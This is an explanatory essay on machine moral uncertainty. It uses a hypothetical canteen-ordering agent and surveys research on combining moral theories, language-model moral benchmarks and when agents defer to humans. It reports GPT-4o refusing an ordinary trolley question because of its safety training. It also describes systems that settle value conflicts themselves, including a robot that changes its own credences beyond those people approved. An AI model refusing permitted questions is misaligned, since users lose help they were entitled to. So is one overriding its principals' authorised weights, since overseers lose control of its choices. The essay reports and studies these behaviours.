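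The robot's 1 per cent is also unusual because Szabo and colleagues define credence as the extent to which a society supports a theory. In their example, the vast majority of the people affected favour utilitarianism. Ignoring a theory with low credence could therefore mean ignoring a small group of people who are sure of it, which is different from ignoring a theory that is almost certainly false. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (Kevin Baum, not the Baum who wrote about self-driving cars) draw a similar distinction between combining moral considerations and combining people's views. They observe that researchers trying to align AI with human values often combine people's views without saying so.

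These rules for combining scores don't change the disagreement test, in which a theory with 0.01 per cent credence has the same veto as one with 60 per cent. To prevent that, the designer has to remove the theory or require a minimum credence or stake before the agent asks.

### Questions outside ethics

Even a complete list of moral theories would not settle the canteen's order. On the view that all suffering counts, the agent also needs to know which animals can suffer. Bourget and Chalmers asked which groups include some conscious members:

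| Group | Accept or lean towards yes | Reject or lean towards no |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 89% | 4% |
| Fish | 65% | 15% |
| Flies | 35% | 38% |
| Plants | 7% | 80% |
| AI systems at the time (2020) | 3% | 82% |
| Future AI systems | 39% | 27% |

These answers depend on rival theories of what consciousness is. The most popular, functionalism, which identifies mental states by what they do, had 33 per cent support. Panpsychism, on which consciousness is a basic feature of matter, had 7.5 per cent. With a 5 per cent cut-off, the agent would have to take panpsychism seriously, and might then have to consider whether its treatment of the salt matters morally.

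Philosophers also disagree about how to choose rationally. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor offers you a transparent box containing a little money and a closed box. You can take both or only the closed box, which contains a fortune only if the predictor expected you to take it alone. Thirty-one per cent of respondents would take only the closed box, 39 per cent would take both, and the rest gave other answers. The dispute is partly about whether to treat your choice as evidence of something it can't cause. This could matter to an agent that runs in a thousand canteens at once, since its decision to order fish in one is good evidence that its copies will order fish in the others.

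MacAskill and colleagues set aside uncertainty about rational choice and about the theory of knowledge, which they say would need a book of its own. Including such questions makes the table grow quickly. Four moral theories, five theories of consciousness and two theories of rational choice give 4 × 5 × 2 = 40 combinations, and each may need its own column. Many columns will contain the same verdicts, but the agent has to check this before merging them.

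### Why write the list down?

An agent without a list still makes moral assumptions. If it orders fish every day because the diners like it, it is acting as though fish don't matter, whether or not anyone decided that they don't. Baum similarly argues that designers who give an AI system a fixed moral view also have to decide whether to count future generations or the AI itself. A written list at least lets people see some of these decisions. A Muslim diner can point out that it ignores halal rules, and an economist can object that it includes four versions of one theory.

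The manager could also test the list by running last month's orders through the agent with three lists, chosen by people who disagree with one another. If an order stays the same with all three, the choice of list did not affect it. If it changes, she can see which theory caused the change and decide whether that theory should stay on the list.

This only works if the list describes what the agent does. The manager can learn very little from the name "deontology" about how the agent will judge a supplier's broken promise, so she needs to see the verdicts as well as the names. She also needs to see which theories the designer considered and rejected, because she can't infer them from the ones on the list. Even then, the people most likely to object are those who can read the list and reach the manager. Future people can't do either, so somebody else will have to notice if the list leaves them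 out.

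## What have machines built to weigh several theories done?

The canteen agent is hypothetical, but researchers have built programs that use several moral theories at once. Most combine the theories' verdicts into a single choice and act on it. None of the systems described here hands a decision to a human because its theories disagree.

### Where the disagreement goes

Baum and Slavkovik divide a machine's moral decision into three stages. In evaluation, the machine works out which features of each option matter morally and how good or bad they make that option. In assessment, it sorts the options into permissible and impermissible. In decision, it picks one of the permissible options, perhaps by cost or convenience.

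Baum and Slavkovik give the example of a program that must decide whether to censor a post containing "Napalm Girl", a famous war photograph of a naked child. Censoring the post would protect children but suppress a historical document. Leaving it up would preserve the document and give people access to a public-domain image, but would somewhat harm the child's dignity. If the program counts the features in each option's favour, censoring scores 1 and leaving the post up scores 2. A rule that requires two favourable features permits only leaving it up, while a rule that excludes any option with an unfavourable feature permits neither. If no option is permitted, they say the program could choose the least objectionable one, ask a human or postpone the decision.

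One method they describe for handling several theories is the weighted average from the canteen's table. If the agent averages during evaluation, the later stages receive only one number for each dish, −15 for the fish and 5 for the plants. Two theories that agreed on those scores would produce the same averages, so the later stages can't detect a conflict. The plants look permissible, and the agent orders them.

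If the agent had run the disagreement test first, neither dish would have passed, and it could then have asked the manager. So whether such a machine detects a disagreement depends on whether it combines the theories before or after it assesses the options.

### Giving each theory a vote

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) trained agents by trial and error, with numerical rewards for good choices. An agent with several theories has a set of rewards for each, and if it adds them up, a theory can gain influence just because its rewards are larger numbers. They propose a principle of proportional say, under which a theory's influence depends on the agent's credence in it and not on the scale of its rewards.

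They tested two ways of applying the principle. In Nash voting, a separate program represents each theory and has a fixed budget of votes to spend for or against actions over a series of decisions. The agent multiplies each program's votes by its credence in that theory and takes the action with the highest total. The programs train against each other, ideally until none could do better by changing only its own votes. In variance voting, which involves no tactical voting, the agent adds up the theories' own scores after equalising their variance.

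The tests were small grid-world versions of the runaway-train case. In one, the agent can push a large man into the train's path, flick a switch that sends it towards two people, or do nothing and let it hit a larger group. The utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed. The deontological theory counts only harm that the agent causes, and treats pushing the man as worse than flicking the switch. With five people in the larger group, the scores are:

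| Action | Utilitarian | Deontological | Average at equal credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 | −2.5 |
| Flick the switch | −2 | −1 | −1.5 |
| Do nothing | −5 | 0 | −2.5 |

The two columns have the same variance here, so the agent can average them without rescaling. Flicking the switch wins whenever the credence in utilitarianism is between 0.25 and 0.75, although neither theory ranks it first. In the experiments, variance voting chose this compromise when the credences were similar. Nash voting almost never did, because the program with more credence could always outvote the other and select its top-ranked action.

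Nash voting could also be insensitive to the stakes. In a version with one bystander on the side track, the theory with more credence won no matter how many people the train was about to hit. The votes became somewhat more sensitive to the stakes when the agent faced two such decisions with one budget of votes, without knowing how many lives the second would involve, because each program could then benefit from saving votes.

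Variance voting took account of the stakes even in a single decision, because Ecoffet and Lehman average each theory's variance over all the situations the agent can encounter. If they rescaled each two-option decision separately, the gap between the options would be equal on every theory. Suppose the main track is equally likely to hold two people or ten. The utilitarian gap between the options is then 1 or 9, and the deontological gap is always 1. After rescaling, the agent flicks the switch to save ten people if its credence in utilitarianism is above about 0.42, but to save two it needs a credence above about 0.86.

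However, an option the agent never chooses can still change the result of variance voting. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action, which scores −300 on the utilitarian theory and −10 on the deontological one. The agent never chose it, but in many cases adding it changed the decision from flicking the switch to doing nothing. If the main track always holds five people, for example, the agent needs a credence in utilitarianism of about 0.89, rather than 0.5, to flick the switch. The doomsday action widens the range of utilitarian scores so much that the difference between one victim and five becomes tiny by comparison. Adding the action had no such effect on Nash voting.

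Ecoffet and Lehman do not recommend one method over the other. They cite a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow, which implies that no voting rule without chance can both respect unanimous preferences and ignore irrelevant options, unless one voter's preferences always decide the outcome. A designer must therefore choose which flaw to accept. That choice can determine whether the agent pushes the man, even when the theories and credences are the same.

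### An AI that chooses transport policy

In *Computer Says I Don't Know*, Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (2021) asked whether a morally uncertain AI would choose differently from a morally certain one. They used an earlier experiment in which 99 Dutch car commuters each accepted or rejected 16 transport schemes. Each scheme raised or lowered car tax by €300 a year, travel time by 20 minutes a working day, serious injuries by 100 a year and deaths by five a year.

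A statistical model sorted the commuters into three groups. About 14 per cent cared only about tax, 65 per cent wanted improvements in everything, especially fewer injuries, and 22 per cent cared mostly about travel time. Each group stands in for a moral theory, and its size represents the credence in that theory, although Martinho and colleagues do not match the groups to any named theories.

The "certain" AI in the study uses one set of preferences fitted to all the commuters. The "uncertain" one scores each policy separately for the three groups and weights the scores by group size. The two AIs chose differently in 85 of 5,000 random pairs of policies, or 1.7 per cent. The policies in those 85 pairs had nearly equal scores, with a gap in the plot of no more than about 0.15. By comparison, the best and worst of the original 16 schemes are 6.8 points apart for one AI and 8.6 for the other.

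It would be a mistake to conclude that moral disagreement makes a difference only 1.7 per cent of the time. Both AIs average over the same commuters, so it isn't surprising that they nearly always agree. The commuters themselves agree much less. The published rank correlations imply that the three groups disagree about which scheme is better in 46 of the 120 possible pairs of original schemes, or 38 per cent. The two AIs rank all 16 in the same order. One of the 46 pairs looks like this:

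| Scheme | Tax group (14%) | Improve-everything group (65%) | Travel-time group (22%) | Uncertain AI | Certain AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower tax and faster journeys, more deaths and injuries | 1.39 | −0.52 | 2.88 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Higher tax and slower journeys, fewer deaths and injuries | −2.43 | 3.56 | −0.40 | 1.88 | 1.33 |

Both AIs choose the safer scheme, although two of the three groups prefer the other one. Their choice may well be right, but a minister who saw only that choice would not learn about the conflict between money, time and lives. Despite the paper's title, neither AI can say that it doesn't know.

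### Planning several steps ahead

In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025), Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues built a planner that weighs several theories over a sequence of actions. It extends the method of *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023), which dealt with single decisions. The planner goes through each way a plan could turn out and checks whether the choice could be faulted in hindsight. A plan is at fault under a theory only if another plan could have turned out better and also looked better in advance. For example, a company that tries to develop a life-saving drug and fails has nothing to regret, because the attempt was worth making, but a company that makes a beauty product instead may regret missing the chance to save lives.

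For each plan, the planner adds up the probabilities of ending in an outcome that is objectionable under at least one theory. It chooses the plan with the lowest total, called its non-acceptability. Stakeholders such as owners, regulators and the people affected choose the theories before anyone uses the system, and can give some priority over others.

In the test case, Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin. His neighbour Carla has some, but he has no permission to enter her house and take it. In a simple version, Hal has a 16 per cent chance of surviving if he waits two hours for a delivery. If he steals Carla's insulin, there is a 60 per cent chance that both live, a 15 per cent chance that only Hal dies, a 15 per cent chance that only Carla dies and a 10 per cent chance that both die. If each death counts as −10, the expected score is −8.4 for waiting and −5 for stealing.

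Stealing is therefore not open to objection under a utilitarian theory, even if it goes badly. But if the stakeholders add an absolute rule against theft and rank it equally, stealing violates that rule however it turns out, so the plan's non-acceptability is at least 1. Waiting has a non-acceptability of 0.84, the chance that Hal dies, so the planner would wait.

In the full experiment, the delivery is 200 minutes away, Hal has a 60 per cent chance of dying in every ten minutes without insulin, and he may be caught on the way. One theory counts only Hal's welfare and another only Carla's.

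| Theories | Chosen plan | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's and Carla's welfare, equal rank | Steal | 0.109 |
| Carla's welfare has priority | Wait | 0 |
| Hal's welfare has priority | Steal | 0 |
| Equal rank, plus a rule against theft | Steal | 0.237 |
| Equal rank, plus a rule against theft without compensation | Steal and leave as much money as possible | 0.147 |

This time the planner steals even with the rule against theft. The rule probably has less effect because Hal often dies before he can take anything, and then there is no theft to condemn.

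Kolker and colleagues say that a score above zero indicates a moral dilemma. The planner could therefore use the score to decide when to ask a human, but it takes the lowest-scoring plan anyway. A planner that asked only when the score was above zero would also fail to ask when Carla's welfare has priority. The score is then zero, even though Hal will almost certainly die and the plan is strongly objectionable under the theory that counts his welfare.

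### Credences that change with the situation

*Accounting for Context* lets a machine adjust its credences to the circumstances. Its example is a firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade. The robot has time to save only one of two rooms. One holds scarce insulin that could save many diabetics if the blockade continues, and the other holds an unconscious patient.

The robot starts with 0.6 credence in utilitarianism, which scores the left room 1 and the right room 0. It has 0.4 credence in a duty-based theory, which scores them 0 and 3 because someone in the right room is in immediate danger. But the robot cannot reliably predict how long the blockade will last, so its utilitarian verdict on the left room gets a reliability of only 0.1. One proposed method works as follows:

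1. For the left room, cap the credence in utilitarianism at 0.1 and leave the duty-based credence at 0.4.
2. Rescale the two so that they sum to 1, which gives 0.2 and 0.8. The left room scores 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2.
3. For the right room, keep the original credences, because both verdicts are reliable. It scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.2.

The robot saves the patient. It would also have done so without the adjustment, by 1.2 to 0.6, and would have changed rooms only if its credence in utilitarianism had been above 0.75.

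A second example replaces the duty-based theory with two-level utilitarianism, which follows moral rules where it has them and calculates consequences where it doesn't. The robot also multiplies each credence by the verdict's reliability instead of capping the credence.

| | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarian score (adjusted credence) | 1 (0.6) | 0 (0.13) |
| Two-level utilitarian score (adjusted credence) | 4 (0.4) | 3 (0.87) |
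| Weighted total | 2.2 | 2.61 |

Both theories prefer the left room, but the robot goes right. An agent using the disagreement test would have gone left without asking anyone.

*Accounting for Context* accepts this result as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every part of the data reverses when the parts are combined. At the University of California, Berkeley, for example, women had higher admission rates than men within departments but a lower rate overall, because more of them applied to the departments that were hardest to get into.

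The comparison explains the arithmetic but does not justify the robot's choice. If we add 3 to both act utilitarian scores, making them 4 and 3, that theory still prefers the left room by one point, but the left room now wins 4 to 3. With ordinary expected choiceworthiness, adding a constant to a theory's scores raises every option equally and does not change the choice. Here the credences differ between the rooms, so the robot's choice can depend on where a designer happened to set a theory's zero.

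### Combine or ask?

Hal's case shows why someone might want a machine to combine theories instead of asking. If the planner waits ten minutes for an answer, Hal has a 60 per cent chance of dying before it arrives. A robot in a burning corridor may have less time.

Combining theories can also be defended when time isn't short. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki, 2023) cites Kyle Bogosian's argument that a machine built on any single theory is unlikely to decide rightly when so many theories compete, and that moral disagreement makes it hard for engineers, policymakers and philosophers to work together. A machine that gives weight to several theories lets these groups cooperate without first agreeing on one. A defender can add that a human who answers the machine's question has to weigh the same considerations and may weigh them differently from one day to the next,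 whereas people can examine a written rule before the machine uses it.

Those who favour deferral object that the result rests on credences nobody authorised the machine to set. Existing systems give this objection some support. Ecoffet and Lehman assume that the credences come from the designer or from a survey. Takeshita and colleagues gave utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics equal weight because roughly equal numbers of philosophers support each. Martinho and colleagues took their credences from 99 car commuters. The robot in *Accounting for Context* changes the credences itself, so it could act on a credence of 0.13 in a theory for which people had approved 0.6.

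The best reply is to get approval in advance, as Kolker and colleagues do by letting stakeholders choose and rank the theories. But stakeholders might reasonably give Carla's welfare priority because she owns the insulin, without realising that the planner would then forbid Hal to impose even a small risk on her to save his life. Their approval would not mean much unless they had seen such consequences first.

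Some decisions may also belong to a particular person, whatever the credences are. Baum and Slavkovik discuss a condition they call liberalism, from the economist Amartya Sen, which leaves certain matters to individuals. Someone who thinks nudity is wrong may want a phone that blocks nude images, and letting other users outvote them would violate their autonomy. In medical triage, a doctor's role may give her the authority to overrule the machine.

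A machine that always returns one answer can also look more confident than a person would be. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) notes that people often decline to choose between patients when the considerations are closely balanced.

Combining the theories is easiest to justify when a delay would do serious harm, and hardest when there is plenty of time and the person whose decision it is can be reached. Many decisions fall between these extremes, so a designer might want a machine that does some of each.

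### Asking about close calls

The machine could combine its theories by default and ask a human only when a small change in its credences would change its action. In the runaway-train example with three options, an agent with 0.5 credence in utilitarianism would flick the switch without asking. At 0.74 it would ask, because a tiny increase would lead it to push the man. This need not produce many questions, since the 85 transport choices on which the two AIs differed were near-ties of this kind and made up less than 2 per cent of the total.

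But this policy can miss serious conflicts. In the pair of transport schemes above, the uncertain AI favours the safer one by 1.4 points, so the choice would not count as a close call and the AI would settle the conflict between tax, travel time and lives without asking anyone.

Nearness to a switch point is also an unreliable guide to the value of an answer. In the canteen, where the switch point is 0.05, a perfect answer from the manager would be worth the following amounts:

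| Credence in the all-suffering view | Order without asking | Value of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Fish | 0.95 |
| 0.05 | Either | 4.75 |
| 0.25 | Plants | 3.75 |
| 0.50 | Plants | 2.50 |
| 0.90 | Plants | 0.50 |

The value of an answer is highest at the switch point and falls slowly above it. At 0.25, five times the switch point, it is still nearly 80 per cent of the maximum. Multiplying every score in the canteen table by 100 would multiply the value of an answer by 100 but leave the switch point unchanged.

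The switch point is more useful for dealing with unauthorised credences. Suppose the manager will not commit to one credence in the all-suffering view but accepts anything from 0.1 to 0.4. The plants win throughout that range, so the agent can order them without choosing a figure for her. If she accepts anything from 0.02 to 0.4, the range includes the switch point and the agent should ask her. This applies the disagreement test to credences instead of theories. The agent asks fewer questions because disagreement between theories no longer requires one when every accepted credence favours the same action.

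The manager would also have to approve the rule for combining the theories. Variance voting would move the switch point to 0.5, so the range from 0.1 to 0.4 would favour the fish.

*Accounting for Context* sketches, as future work, how an assistant might learn such weights by talking to its user. In its example, Sally is choosing between holidays in Malaga and Lanzarote, and prefers Malaga for its smaller carbon footprint. Her assistant reminds her that she has previously preferred places with better-value hotels, which favours Lanzarote. She replies that sustainability matters more this time because the weather will be good and she will hardly be in the hotel. The assistant stores what it has learned about her values. It would also need to store her reason, since she might give the hotel more weight on a rainy holiday.

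## Can today's AI models run the test?

Engineers told the planners and voting systems what each theory values. An agent built on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text, has to work this out itself from an email or a supplier's catalogue. To run the disagreement test on Wednesday's lunch, it must notice that the suffering of fish might matter, say which dish each view recommends, judge how much is at stake and ask the manager before ordering. If it fails at any of these steps, the manager may hear nothing, and she couldn't tell this failure from a case where the theories agree.

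### Noticing what matters

*MoReBench* (2025) tests models on 1,000 moral dilemmas, such as whether an AI research agent should bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for each dilemma, describing what good reasoning would include or avoid. Another language model then used these criteria to check the reasoning that 14 models produced before they answered. On average, the models met 81 per cent of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but 53 per cent of those about identifying relevant considerations and 48 per cent of those about weighing them.

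Scores for identifying considerations ranged from 32 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 69 per cent for Qwen3-235B, with GPT-5 at 56 and Claude Opus 4.1 at 53. However, some companies release only summaries of their models' reasoning, so a model may have considered something that its summary leaves out.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the comparison was unfair. The philosophers listed everything a good answer should mention, while the models just answered. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked seven models to write their own lists of criteria for 100 of the dilemmas, and scored the lists by how many of the philosophers' points they captured. Five of the models scored as follows:

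| Model | Score for its list | Score for its ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |

Two small, older models scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro for their lists of moral considerations. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models can identify most of what matters morally in these cases, but the automated judge may also give high scores too easily to lists of fairly general points. Either way, the canteen agent's designer should have it list the moral considerations before it chooses a dish, because a model that would include fish suffering in a list may leave it out when only asked to order lunch.

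Zhu and Lazar also found that 44 per cent of the philosophers' criteria were more specific than the benchmark's instructions allowed. GPT-5.4 rewrote them and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. The average score for 13 models' ordinary answers then rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Even Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, rose from 69.7 to 89.0. It is hard to tell how much of this gain comes from correcting an unfair standard and how much from lowering it.

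In both studies, the model was given a dilemma that somebody had already identified and written up. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that test the moral competence of language models. In only one did the model have to pick out the morally relevant details from a raw stream of information. They compare the usual method to doing 99 per cent of the work for the model and testing it on the last 1 per cent. The canteen agent has to start with a catalogue of prices and delivery times and notice for itself that people disagree about fish.

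### Stating what each theory recommends

*MoReBench* has another 150 dilemmas that test reasoning within a named theory, 30 for each of five theories. The average scores were 65.9 for Kantian ethics, 64.8 for Bentham's utilitarianism, 58.0 for Aristotle's virtue ethics and 56.7 for David Gauthier's contractarianism, which bases morality on agreements between self-interested people. The fifth theory was T. M. Scanlon's contractualism. Individual models' scores differed much more. On virtue ethics, Qwen3-235B scored 74.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 27.9. An agent may therefore fill in some columns of its verdict table much better than others, depending on its model.

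These scores measure the quality of the reasoning, not whether the verdict is right. When experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the benchmark's dilemmas, the two sets scored almost the same, 0.53 and 0.55. That suits a benchmark of hard cases, but the disagreement test depends on verdicts, and a model could write well about duty and dignity and still pick the wrong dish as the Kantian choice.

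In *Pull or Not to Pull?*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025) presented 27 versions of the runaway-train case to 14 models, including OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1. They told each model to answer as an ethics expert guided by one of ten outlooks, such as utilitarianism, deontology or loyalty to family. The models' choices varied significantly with the outlook, so naming a theory does affect the verdict. But that doesn't show that the theory supports the new verdict. Comparing the answers with public votes, as the paper did, doesn't show this either, because the voters were not trying to answer as utilitarians or Kantians.

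A model should also apply a theory consistently when someone rewords the question. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) asked models three versions of each question under a single theory, translated the answers into formal logic and counted the pairs that contradicted each other. The share of contradictory pairs ranged from almost zero to 78 per cent, depending on the theory and the scenario. But there were only three pairs per scenario for each model, and AI agents did part of the translation. The versions also raised slightly different moral tensions, so some of the apparent contradictions may be reasonable answers to different questions. The three models, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, are fairly small, so the rates may not apply to leading models.

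The wording of a question can also make a model's moral position look different from what it is. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported in 2025 that GPT-4o gave fewer utilitarian answers to the runaway-train case than o1-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, found that GPT-4o's low rate came from refusals, because the question "Should I…?" triggered its safety training. When he asked whether the act was morally permissible, all four OpenAI models he tested, including GPT-4o, tended to give the utilitarian answer. If the canteen agent counted a refusal as a duty-based answer, it would record a moral conflict that did not exist.

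It is harder to check whether a model's version of a theory is faithful or a caricature. Nokhiz and colleagues describe deontology as disregarding outcomes. But *Beyond Binary Moral Judgment* (Aijaz, Goel and colleagues, 2026) includes W. D. Ross's deontological theory, in which duties can compete and the agent has to balance them in context. A strict deontology that disregards outcomes might forbid a lie that would save a life, while Ross's could permit it. If a model always uses the strict version, the agent will find conflicts with utilitarianism that many deontologists would deny. The theory dilemmas in *MoReBench* come closest to testing faithfulness, because experts wrote the criteria for a particular philosopher's version of each theory.

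### Judging how far the theories differ

Aijaz and colleagues built a program that reads a case and assigns shares to consequentialism, virtue ethics and deontology that add up to 1. They developed it on 450 cases, 30 for each of 15 narrower theories. Many came from online forums, and DeepSeek wrote more where there were too few. The program classified cases with 88.89 per cent accuracy.

The three shares indicate which theories best explain a decision and the reasons given for it, so they can split evenly even when the theories recommend the same action. Aijaz and colleagues give the example of withholding information, which someone might justify by the harm it prevents, by an institution's rules or by care for a vulnerable person. The program could split that case three ways although everyone agrees about what to do. In the canteen case, both views judge the dishes by their consequences,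 so the program could assign the whole case to consequentialism even though one view recommends the fish and the other the plants.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* gives some evidence about how models weigh considerations. Nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, chose between two patients who needed the same kidney. When one patient was better placed in every respect, the models chose as people did. When the considerations conflicted, most models often favoured the patient most people would not have chosen. The two DeepSeek models, for example, preferred the younger patient regardless of health or drinking habits. People also tended to favour younger patients, but might choose an older one if the younger drank heavily and had a serious illness.

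The models were therefore closest to human judgement in cases where the disagreement test is least useful. An agent that always puts one consideration first may also be unable to tell a close decision from an easy one.

### Stopping to ask

In another experiment, *Who Gets the Kidney?* let people and models flip a coin instead of choosing a patient. People did so in most kinds of cases, but the models almost never did. Claude 3.5 Haiku flipped a coin more often than the other models, though much less often than people. Replacing the coin flip with the option "I need more information" made little difference for most models.

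The researchers then trained four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by human volunteers. The models became indecisive more often, but more than 60 per cent of their indecisive answers were in cases where the volunteer had made a choice. They also failed to express indecision in more than 75 per cent of the cases where the volunteer had expressed it. A designer could therefore train the canteen agent to hesitate more without teaching it when to hesitate. For example, it might ask the manager about the napkins but order the fish without asking.

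A model might behave differently if it could consult a doctor instead of flipping a coin, but there is little evidence either way. Of the 69 papers in the survey by Snoswell and colleagues, only three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information to make a sound moral judgement. Ding and colleagues ruled out asking by instructing the models to answer without evasion. Snoswell and colleagues call for tests of how well models judge the value of moral information, as the canteen agent needs to do before it interrupts the manager.

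The kidney study used models from 2024 and 2025. The newest models in Zhu and Lazar's comparison, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, are from early 2026. They wrote and answered criteria with no one to defer to. Their developers have since released more capable models, which may be better at asking, but none of these studies tested that.

### The model's own leanings

If one model lists the plausible theories, fills in the table and decides whether there is a conflict, its own moral leanings can affect every step. The informal comparison *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey* asked five older models how they would answer the philosophers' survey if they had opinions. Four of them gave these answers:

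| Model | Ethical theory | Eating animals | Push a man in front of a train to save others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Deontology | Vegan | No |
| GPT-4o | Virtue ethics | Vegan | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Virtue ethics | Vegetarian | No |
| Gemini 1.5 | Consequentialism and deontology combined | Omnivore, with ethical limits | No |

The fifth model, Grok-2, also answered in favour of eating meat. The post shows only one set of answers from each model, so the answers may not be stable. But if they reflect lasting tendencies, the canteen's choice of model could affect its menu even if the manager never asks the model for its opinion.

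A model that treats eating meat as acceptable might give the all-suffering view so little credence that it falls below the designer's cut-off. The agent would then drop the view and find that the remaining theories agree. Alternatively, the model could keep the view but lower the weight of fish suffering from the original table's 0.1 to, say, 0.004. The fish would then score 10 − (1,000 × 0.004) = 6, against 5 for the plants. Both views would favour the fish, and the agent would order it without asking. Any weight below 0.005 has the same effect.

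Asking a model which theory it prefers may not reveal such a leaning. GPT-4o chose virtue ethics, but it justified pushing the man on the grounds that this minimised harm.

Using another model as a checker may introduce that model's biases. Zhu and Lazar used GPT-5.4 to judge which points appeared only in the philosophers' lists and which only in the models'. Across 11 models, there were 2.26 points unique to the models for every one unique to the philosophers. The ratio was 4.44 for GPT-5.4's own lists and 2.88 for the next highest model, Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 may write fuller lists, and a separate measure of text similarity had to confirm each point. But bias in GPT-5.4's judgements towards its own reasoning would produce the same pattern.

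Repeating the test does not remove a stable leaning either. Oliver, Crawley and colleagues, in *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, had six models rate the wrongness of 90 short scenarios five times. The ratings were mostly stable, and the models had broadly similar priorities. They rated unfairness 2.86 on average and disloyalty 1.50, on a scale from 0 to 4. If the models undervalue loyalty, the canteen agent won't discover this by averaging several runs or consulting another company's model.

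### Checking the table

A designer can still prevent some of these errors by having the agent fill in each column in a separate run, given only one theory and the facts, and having an ordinary program compare the verdicts. The model then could not adjust one column to match another or to justify a dish it had already chosen. A bias that affects every run would remain, so someone other than the model should choose the theories and set the most important weights.

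*Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) recommends repeating each prompt in a fresh context and trying versions that change only one theoretically relevant feature. In the canteen, doubling the number of fish killed should lower the fish dish's score on the all-suffering view but not its score on the humans-only view. If both scores fall, the model is mixing up the two views. The designer should also check that adding irrelevant details doesn't change the scores. Zhu and Lazar cite research in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent, even in fairly clear cases.

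A designer could also check whether the table affects the decision at all, by changing the scores and seeing whether the agent changes its order. If the agent orders the fish whatever the table contains, the table does not explain its choice. None of the papers in the survey by Snoswell and colleagues tested whether a model's justification was the real basis for its verdict.

Finally, the manager needs to check some of the decisions the agent did not refer to her, because any conflicts it missed will be among them. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 purchases in a month and asks about 20 of them. If she checks 60 of the other 980 at random, she would have about a 5 per cent chance of finding no missed conflicts even if there were 46. If she checked 300, she would have the same chance of finding none if there were only eight, but this would take up much of the time the agent was meant to save.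 She could reduce the work by checking every large contract and only a small sample of the rest.

### Practical judgement instead of theories

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing how it wants its Claude models to think and behave. It gives more importance to ethical practice than to theorising. Anthropic asks Claude to handle real situations sensibly, to treat moral intuitions as evidence even when no theory explains them, and to spread its credence over different moral views instead of adopting one fixed framework. However, the constitution contains no instruction to work out what each view recommends before acting.

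Under the constitution, Claude should also keep to conventional, expected behaviour by default. If it has doubts about a task, it should usually raise them, ask for further authorisation or decline. It should preferably do this before it starts, because a half-finished task can do more harm than one that is finished or never begun. On simple tasks, it should not check in more often than necessary.

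OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, tells them to weigh the downsides of a wrong assumption against those of asking. It also tells them to be careful about side effects, especially irreversible ones. These rules would lead the canteen agent to ask about an unclear delivery address or an expensive contract it could not cancel. But the Wednesday fish order is cheap and the instructions are clear, so the agent might place it without asking, even though the moral views disagree.

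Relying on practical judgement has several advantages. Most people who treat others well have never compared Kant with Bentham, and the commissioners who wrote rules for medical research agreed about cases more easily than about reasons. Someone with good judgement can also respond to a consideration that all the listed theories miss. Filling in the table also gives a model more opportunities to make mistakes. If it gets each cell right 90 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, a table with two dishes and five theories has a 35 per cent chance of being entirely correct. Not every wrong cell would change the order, but a model that recognises a bad choice directly would avoid these errors.

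The main drawback of practical judgement is that it is harder to audit. If the agent orders the fish because this seems reasonable, the manager can ask why, but the answer may be persuasive and have nothing to do with the choice. A table of weights is easier to audit, but only if it determines the order. The manager can then see that the agent gave fish suffering a weight of 0.004, object to that number and find every other order that depended on it.

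The manager can also test the agent's practical judgement by its results, for example by having it redo last year's orders and comparing its choices with those of people she trusts. She would learn less about unfamiliar purchases than familiar ones, and the people she trusts may share the agent's blind spots. Most canteens serve fish, so an agent that favours conventional behaviour has a reason to order it without asking. Anthropic's constitution lists the interests of non-human beings that matter morally among the things Claude should weigh, but it leaves Claude to judge whether cod are among those beings.

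The canteen could combine the two methods by letting the agent use its judgement for everyday orders and running the table separately on a sample of them. The manager would then review the orders where the theories disagreed but the agent had not identified anything to ask about.
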